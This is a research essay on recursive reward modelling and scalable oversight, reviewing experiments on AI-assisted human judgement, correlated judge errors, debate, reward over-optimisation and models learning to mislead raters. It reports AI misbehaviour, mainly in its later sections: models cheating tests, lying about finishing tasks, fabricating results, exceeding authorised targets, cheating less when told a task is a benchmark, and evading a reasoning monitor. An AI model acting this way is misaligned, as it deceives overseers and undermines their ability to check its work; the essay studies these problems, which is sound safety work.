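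Multiplying the chances assumes that the games are independent. Errors that pass from one generation to the next break this assumption. In the four-step example, suppose every AI that passes is still slightly flawed, so that each Guard after the first loses another 50 points of skill. The chance of success then falls from 33% to 20%. But if the Guards tended to win or lose together, the chain would do better than 33%. In the extreme case where winning the first game guaranteed winning the rest, it would succeed 76% of the time.

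The model also assumes that failures are never repaired. A real developer might discover that an AI had got past its overseer and train it again. If a separate check caught half of the failures at each of the four steps, and each new attempt had the same odds as the first, the chance of success would rise from 33% to 56%. Over eight steps, it would still fall to 31%. Repair therefore makes a chain last longer, but an endless chain would need undetected failures to become rarer at each step.

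The games are also imperfect stand-ins for oversight:

- In backdoor code, most of the hidden faults were simple conditions that a human reviewer would usually spot. More able Houdinis were no better at hiding faults and won more often only because more of their faults worked. That advantage may disappear once nearly all of them work.
- In wargames, another AI narrated the story and decided whether Houdini had escaped. Describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.
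- In debate, the result depended on the questions. On one of the four sets, neither side improved much with ability.

Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive the Guard, and they warn that models trained to deceive might do it better. But an early RRM assistant might not be trying to deceive anyone, and people would take part at every step. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for RRM. The condition on the slopes is more useful, because researchers can tell from it what to measure.

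### Can a successor unlearn its teacher's mistakes?

Some evidence suggests that an AI can do better than the judgements it learned from. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' average of 79.2%.

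In terms of the earlier calculation, the larger models inherited only part of their supervisors' error. They gave the right answer on 72% of the questions that a supervisor got wrong but that they would have got right if trained on correct labels.

This result is hopeful for RRM, but it comes from ordinary language tasks. In the OpenAI experiments that Leike described, such gains hardly extended to reward modelling, the skill each RRM generation has to pass on. Goel and colleagues also didn't continue for several generations. They found that the larger model gained less when its mistakes were more like its supervisor's, so the correction depends on the two models making different mistakes.

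### Assistants with the same blind spots

An ensemble of AI models can't reduce errors much if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

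Kim and colleagues also marked models' answers using a judge model's answers as the key. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because they were marked wrong whenever they were right and the judge was not. An RRM assistant that judged like this would mark its successor down for correct answers that the assistant itself had got wrong. But RRM assistants can also ask for evidence, and comparing answers with a fixed key doesn't test whether that helps.

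Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges decide whether written answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

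Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken an ensemble. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. If their errors had been independent, all nine would very rarely have been wrong on the same item, but this happened on 51 of 1,000 items.

The size of this effect depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Here it was 0.39. A standard formula treats k judges with an average correlation of r as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. For nine judges this comes to 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was little or no better than its best single member. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators,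 so on debatable sentences, judges that were "wrong" together may only have shared a different interpretation.

Mixing different kinds of AI doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types of AI judge, and the correlation persisted with each company's higher-tier model. The data couldn't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

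Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different kind of overseer may help so little. They consider two overseers that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one overseer accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, this would rise to 2.1%, about four times as often. Removing the correlation would reduce these shared errors, but so would using a more accurate overseer, and an overseer from another model family may be less accurate.

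Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models drawn from 15 open models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. The models were judging a fixed list of claims, and the researchers note that errors may coincide more often when one model judges another's work.

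A user can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models separately about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But the check misses the mistake if both models say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, because their answers are consistent.

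In recursive reward modelling, assistants that are copies of the newest AI match its ability, but they are especially likely to share its blind spots, and training can then reward mistakes they miss. An older or different assistant may make more varied mistakes, but it may also make more of them.

Human judges could supply some of the missing variety. On Kohli's measure, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel on the same three sets of questions. But the human share of the judging shrinks with each generation of RRM.

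## How much has AI help improved human judgement in experiments?

People make the final judgement at every step of RRM, so the method depends on how much better they judge with AI help than without it. Since 2021, researchers have tested this on book summaries, exam questions, code and debates. In most of these experiments, people judged better with help. It is much harder to test whether help would still improve their judgement on work that nobody can judge alone.

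### Why the ceiling is hard to test

Researchers can tell whether an assisted human judged correctly only if they know the right verdict. They can therefore score assisted humans only on questions that someone can already settle, not on tasks beyond human judgement.

The usual compromise is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. People without the expertise try to get reliable answers from the AI, and experts grade the results at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gives the example of people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on debunked studies and uninformed social media posts.

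Sandwiching can show how close AI help brings non-experts to expert level, but not what happens above that level, where a ceiling would matter most. Leike said in his 2024 talk that at some point there is no better-qualified person left to pay for the right answers. Researchers also can't always test an AI's plan by carrying it out, for example when the plan might harm someone.

Leike suggested that researchers take a piece of work of unknown quality and deliberately plant flaws in it. They then know which version is better, even if they couldn't have judged the original. If humans with AI help can't tell the two versions apart, that is direct evidence of a ceiling on what they can evaluate. If they can, that is weaker evidence that they would catch an AI's own flaws, because the flaws people think of planting may not resemble the ones an AI makes. Leike therefore wanted to train AIs to plant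 flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible.

To give direct evidence about how far RRM can scale, an experiment needs more than one level of help, so that assistants help people judge the work of other assistants. The work must also be hard enough that people start to fail even with help.

### Critiques of critiques

The oversight games of Engels and colleagues had no human players. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested several levels of help with human judges. It started from the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. Someone who can't check a long proof may still be able to check a comment that one particular step is wrong. If that comment is also too hard to check, they might be able to check a comment on it.

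The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They answered multiple-choice exam questions with different amounts of help:

- At level one, they saw two proposed answers with the reasoning behind them.
- At level two, they also saw two critiques of those answers.
- At level three, they also saw two critiques of the critiques.

In the first part of the study, people wrote all of this material. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% without help to 83% at level one, 91% at level two and 94% at level three. On an English reading test, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67% at the same levels.

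Some of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. A level-three judgement draws on six earlier pieces of work, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a vote among seven people working alone. The vote was right 86% of the time in maths and 57% in English, so the critiques also helped. The second level added less. Across five subjects, level-two judges beat a vote among level-one judges by 0 to 4 percentage points, for about the same total effort. Each subject had 64 questions, so 4 points is two or three questions.

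In the second part, which is closer to RRM, AI wrote the answers and critiques. The researchers used a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5 and chose harder questions on which both versions did better than the participants.

| Questions and model | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With AI critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
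| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| Average for the AI work being judged | – | 56.8% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came at the first level, when people saw answers from an AI that was better at the exam than they were. Critiques added about 2 points on average, and critiques of critiques added nothing. In three of the four tests, people did worse at level three than at level two.

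These differences are small. If each test had 64 questions, which is consistent with the scores, the three falls were between one and three questions each, and the one rise was five. The results therefore don't prove that help stops working after two levels, but they give little reason to think a fourth or fifth level would add much. Wen and colleagues stress that people usually did better than the AI work they were judging. On average, people did better by about 5 points at the first two levels and 2 points at the third.

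The choice of questions also favoured the method, because the researchers dropped those that the model always got right or always got wrong. When a model always gets a question wrong, its answers and critiques are likely to share the same mistake, so an assisted human seems most likely to fail on these questions. A separate test without people suggests how serious this could be. Another Qwen model judged pairs of its own answers. When one answer was right and the other wrong, it ended up with the right answer 56% of the time. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and further levels of critique raised this to at most 1.6%. A person might notice what the model missed, but the human trial left out the questions that would have best tested this.

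The exam questions were too hard for most of the participants, but not for a good maths or English teacher. Wen and colleagues also used the models as they were, whereas RRM would train them on the judgements.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI had tried a recursive method four years earlier, and did train a model on the judgements. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used a program to split a novel into short passages. People compared the model's summaries of each passage, and the model trained on their choices. The program then joined several summaries together, the model summarised the joined text, and people compared the results. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, which took up to three rounds of joining.

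Wu and colleagues say that this counts as a form of RRM if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. Someone comparing two summaries of a whole book could read a few pages of lower summaries instead of more than 100,000 words. Collecting judgements from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much.

To test the model, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

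One of the model's mistakes shows how an error can pass up the tree of summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Judges at the next level compared each new summary with the summaries below it, not with the novel. A new summary that repeated the marriage proposal would have looked accurate to them, and one that left it out might have looked incomplete.

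Wu and colleagues found that mistakes accumulated this way, and whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level. Training on the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with one round of joining, did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The last model they trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suggest several causes, including the order of training, so the result may reflect their set-up more than recursion in general.

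Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody now needs to split up the task of summarising one. But a user who judges a report without seeing the material it was based on could still miss the same kind of mistake. The experiment did not approach the method's limit, since anyone willing to read the book could judge its summary.

### Help with finding flaws

OpenAI's next experiment returned to a single level of AI help and measured how it affected the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave people a text and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. Participants listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms written by an AI. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

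To test whether people were listing more criticisms just because they accepted bad suggestions, the researchers had some participants write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% of the time without. The participants who wrote the summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were fair. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

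In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that this result made him much more optimistic about RRM, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He also offers a less exciting explanation, that the participants may not have been very careful. The details fit that explanation fairly well: most of the extra flaws were minor, people needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, and even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

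The effect of model size was more encouraging. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. RRM needs this trend to continue, so that assistants keep up with the AIs they help to judge. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to believe the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold once both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

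### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

An assistant can only help with flaws that it puts into words. To estimate how much goes unsaid, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries of the same text and then chose between them in two ways:

1. The model gave the probability that each summary contained a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower probability.
2. The model wrote a criticism of each summary, people decided whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

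The first method picked better summaries, which means the model can detect problems that its criticisms don't convey. The difference, called the discriminator-critique gap, stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability.

Among the simpler tasks, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but the written criticisms did better in reading comprehension and addition. They may have done better because people check them, so the model can point to something it is unsure about and let the person decide.

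A gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw and failed to report it. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor, without being able to identify what is wrong with a particular summary. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, but found it worrying that it didn't shrink with model size. For RRM, a constant gap is better than a growing one, but it still means that more capable assistants won't necessarily report a larger share of the flaws they detect.

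### Non-experts with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version of sandwiching. Participants could ask an Anthropic chatbot anything before answering a multiple-choice question. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
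|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the chatbot, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than unaided people or the chatbot alone, and closed more than half the gap to the experts. They learned to ask for single facts before asking the whole question, to distrust the chatbot's arithmetic, and to restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer. They also found that it sometimes agreed with their mistakes.

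Each group began with only five people, and the researchers left out one from each because that person had scored over 80% without help, well above the chatbot. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of using the chatbot worked. Someone supervising an AI on a task that nobody can judge would not have this feedback.

When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, the group was 99% sure of its answer to 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong. These made up most of the group's 22 mistakes. The story questions followed the same pattern. The calculation exaggerates the group's certainty, because it treats the four people as independent although they all used the same chatbot. Even so, such overconfidence is a problem for Leike's rule of rejecting work that comes without evidence, because people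 can't apply the rule to an answer that has already convinced them.

### Reviewing code

OpenAI tried the idea on the kind of work its models were doing for customers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out bugs in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. Other contractors then reviewed the code, with or without CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review.

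CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. When the researchers tested it on ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors with CriticGPT's help covered the serious problems much more fully than contractors working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT did by itself. The contractors helped mainly by removing some of the nonexistent bugs that CriticGPT often reported. They less often added problems that it had missed.

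The critic also found mistakes that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they sent the answer and the report to people for review. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without such reports, a second contractor marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reviewers saw only answers the critic had flagged, but flagging answers for people to check is itself useful.

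RRM needs the assisted human to choose correctly, and finding more bugs doesn't guarantee that. Leike described a further test that comes closest to measuring this, in which contractors had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. The researchers knew the right answers from automatic tests. Contractors with CriticGPT did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance, and Leike called the result a resounding "maybe".

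He reported a clearer result from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to write maths solutions that people could check. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and needed less time. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at this. The questions were easy, and the researchers used the short time limit to make the solutions hard to judge.

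McAleese and colleagues described their critic as only the first step of RRM. They didn't know when a second step would be worthwhile, or whether critiques would work for RRM at all. They also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, because it would have been too expensive. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases but add its own, and that a bias shared by all the ratings could make training worse. Most of the code was short, and they hadn't studied bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

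### Debates with a judge

None of these experiments gave the assistant an opponent to point out its mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used stories from the same collection as Bowman and colleagues, but the judges couldn't see the story at all. Two AIs that could see it argued for different answers, and software checked whether their quotations were real.

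Human judges who saw debates between AIs were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. With a single AI adviser, instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. When the judge was an AI, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive lone advisers led to less accurate ones. An RRM assistant doesn't have to defend an assigned answer, so it is only partly comparable to the lone adviser.

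The human judges also knew fairly well when they might be wrong. Keeping only the verdicts that judges were at least 75% sure of removed about a third of the questions but cut the error rate from 12% to 6%. This supports Leike's idea that people can make judgements safer by refusing to give some of them, and it gives a rough estimate of how many they would have to withhold.

However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't read the story. People who can read it answer about 89% of such questions correctly, so debate brought the judges almost to the level they could have reached by reading. Khan and colleagues also say that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story.

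Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges that lacked ability as well as judges that lacked information. They replaced the human judges with AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters, which let them cover nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than a single adviser on all nine tasks.

The more important comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Debate helped on the three tasks where only the debaters could see a text. On the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often less capable, and debate helped only a little or not at all. These six tasks are closer to the situation RRM is for, in which the judge has all the information and still can't work out whether an answer is right.

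This is a warning sign for assisted judgement, but it doesn't prove that there is a limit. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' earlier training had prepared them to answer questions directly rather than weigh two arguments. They also didn't train the debaters through debate, which was part of the original proposal. Human judges might do better, too, since in Khan and colleagues' experiment they were right 12 percentage points more often than the best AI judge.

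Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A single adviser persuaded the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting its wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that AI users today usually question one model and then decide whether to accept its answer, much like a judge with a single adviser. Its evidence on how judges perform in that position comes from trials from 2023 and 2024.

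### What AI companies do in practice

Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented use of scalable oversight in production, though OpenAI's code critic came close. McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's outputs, and took most of their examples from the process that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. But they don't report that OpenAI trained any released model on ratings made with the critic's help, so their paper doesn't document use in production. A company could also use scalable oversight without publishing anything about it.

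Companies do describe using AI to check the work of AI. Leike said in 2024 that developers already used models to score other models in training and to monitor them after release. More recent accounts collected by Bodkin and colleagues suggest that people now read less of the work themselves. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that Anthropic had reached a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or two generations of models earlier.

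An AI that reads another AI's work for a person acts as an RRM assistant only if that person then uses its report to judge the work. Bodkin and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their AI does and how often people intervene, but none on how well staff understand the results. Readers therefore can't tell from those figures whether the AI reading the work is improving human judgement or replacing it.

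## What does training produce once the assisted human can no longer judge?

Nothing in RRM stops training when the assisted user can no longer judge the drafts. Until then, the drafts people approve are mostly the better ones. After that point, training still rewards the drafts they approve, even though approval is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

Suppose an AI writes reviews of the medical evidence on new treatments. At first, 60% of its reviews are sound, 20% contain an arithmetic error, and 20% leave out a trial unfavourable to the treatment. An assistant checks the arithmetic, so the user rejects 90% of the reviews with arithmetic errors. Nobody has a list of all the trials, so the user rejects only 10% of the reviews with omissions. The user also rejects 20% of the sound reviews, because including the unfavourable trial makes their conclusions less definite. For simplicity, suppose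 each new version of the AI writes each kind of review in proportion to the approvals that kind received in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Sound reviews | Reviews with a wrong sum | Reviews with a missing trial | Share the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| 1 | 71% | 3% | 26% | 81% |
| 5 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 84% |
| 10 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 22% | 0% | 78% | 88% |

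The first round helps because it removes most of the wrong sums. After that, the reviews get worse while approval keeps rising, so someone who saw only the last column would think the training was going well.

Omissions take over here because the user approves 90% of the reviews that contain them, but only 80% of the sound ones. If the user approved 95% of the sound reviews, omissions would slowly die out, though they would still spoil 16% of the reviews after ten rounds. So errors that people rarely catch last longer than other errors in either case, but they spread only when they help to win approval. This can happen without the AI intending it, since the AI may not know that the missing trial exists. An AI that did know but reported what the user would conclude anyway would get the same approval.

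In an early real example, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this as a tractable problem, and a second camera might well have fixed it. The general problem is that models can exploit the difference between good work and work that people rate as good. They class this as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

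Mistaken ratings still contain some information. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that if developers knew the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they could treat the rating as praise for holding the ball. Their work is theoretical, and the method requires a good enough model of the rater's beliefs.

### Over-optimising a reward model

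A reward model can predict the rater's judgements poorly, and those judgements can also be wrong. Most measurements of over-optimisation concern the first problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they always knew the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

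One way they optimised was to have the language model write n answers and let the small reward model pick its favourite. The true score, measured from where it started, then followed the formula:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

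Gao and colleagues found that bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. A larger language model's true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one's, so the larger model didn't over-optimise any sooner. This is mildly encouraging for RRM, where each agent is more capable than the last, but they compared only two sizes of language model.

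Ordinary random error would not explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, picking answers with higher scores always raises quality on average, though by less than it raises the score. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. A drop in quality requires another kind of error, such as a type of answer that scores well because it is bad in a way the reward model misses.

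Collecting more comparisons helps little. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 50,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the achievable gain by about 10%, and doubling the gain achievable with 50,000 would take about six quintillion. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation. Training beyond what the data supports risks over-optimisation.

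Developers who know this can stop training early, but Gao and colleagues located the peak using the true score, which users past the ceiling don't have. The calculations by Aouad and colleagues also assume that any errors the rater makes are random. If the rater never notices missing trials, more ratings only make the reward model copy that error more closely.

### Getting better at convincing people

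Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the errors of human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with ordinary methods and no instruction to deceive, and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training. For reading questions, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, people had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could run it.

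| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | People's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

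The models' answers hardly became more correct. On the reading questions, the people started only slightly above chance, and in one case they ended up below it.

The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Training made the models' arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more believable to people. It also made their wrong programs harder to read, with fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first. One program from after training passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training.

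The flawed reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

This is the best direct evidence of what happens when people train an AI on work they can barely judge. It is limited as evidence about RRM because the models were small and are now old, and the judges had little time and no AI help. A decent assistant would probably have caught some of the invented evidence, but the assisted human would then have a different weak point, and the experiment gives no reason to think the model wouldn't learn to exploit it. The programming reward also came from two simple tests rather than from people. Wen and colleagues chose it because their reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and it agreed with human verdicts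 nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

### What recent models do

The nearest evidence for current models comes from system cards, the reports companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. One common test gives the model a programming task that nobody could complete honestly and checks whether it reports that it failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts.

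The 29% comes from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. The earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex lied in 7% and 10% of attempts. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on any of Apollo's other tests of covert action, so the lying was not a general pattern.

Such percentages depend on what counts as a lie. In an update to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered the older GPT-5's rate on the impossible task from 57% to 2.1%. Comparing models on the same test under the same definition is more informative than any single figure.

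Later results from 2026 were mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than earlier models to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol, the strongest version, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks.

Other measures improved a great deal. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its own code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed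 Fable 5's system card.

A falling rate of measured cheating can mean that a model cheats less overall or only where someone is checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, gives reason for caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

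Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model. At first, peralice thought even these cases were false alarms from a faulty grader. When peralice looked more closely, it turned out that Fable had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the code did. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the false claims nearly fooled a person who was looking for cheating.

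Misbehaviour is also harder to catch when a model doesn't describe it in its written reasoning. According to Digital Applied, a monitor that read Fable 5's reasoning in sabotage tests caught every case while the model narrated its actions, but missed 9.2% of the sabotage when it stopped.

An AI assistant may also be biased in favour of the work it checks. Goel and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. If copies of the newest model help a user compare that model's drafts with an expert's, the user may hear more about the faults in the expert's drafts.

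In the results on cheating and false claims, the testers could tell what had happened because they knew the tasks were impossible or had the code in front of them. The results therefore don't show how models behave once the assisted human can no longer judge. Companies also train these models on both automatic tests and human ratings, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two. They do show that capable models sometimes claim credit for work they haven't done, which is the behaviour that approval would reward if nobody could check.

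### Failures that show and failures that don't

When assisted judgement fails, people may notice. They say they can't tell which draft is better, or two of them judge the same draft separately and disagree. Their ratings are then mostly noise, so the reward model learns little from them and the AI stops improving. This wastes money but does limited harm, because the user knows to stop.

METR, which estimates how long a task an AI can complete, ran into this kind of failure with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that METR's estimate was either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. The measurement was nearly useless, but the problem was obvious to everyone.

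The more dangerous failure is when people confidently approve bad work. Writing about AI-written safety research, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between developers who know they have no solution and developers who wrongly believe they have one. Leike's rule of rejecting whatever lacks evidence protects users only if they doubt the work.

Training can turn failures that leave the user in doubt into failures that don't, because users are less likely to approve a draft they doubt. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people marked more wrong answers to reading questions as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that people knew the programming problems were hard, so they rarely felt sure a program had no bugs. Accepting only answers they were completely sure of would have made users safer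 with the programs, but not with the reading questions.

Asking more people, or asking them how sure they are, is therefore a good test for failures that show up as disagreement or doubt. Someone needs information that the assisted human didn't have to find the other failures.

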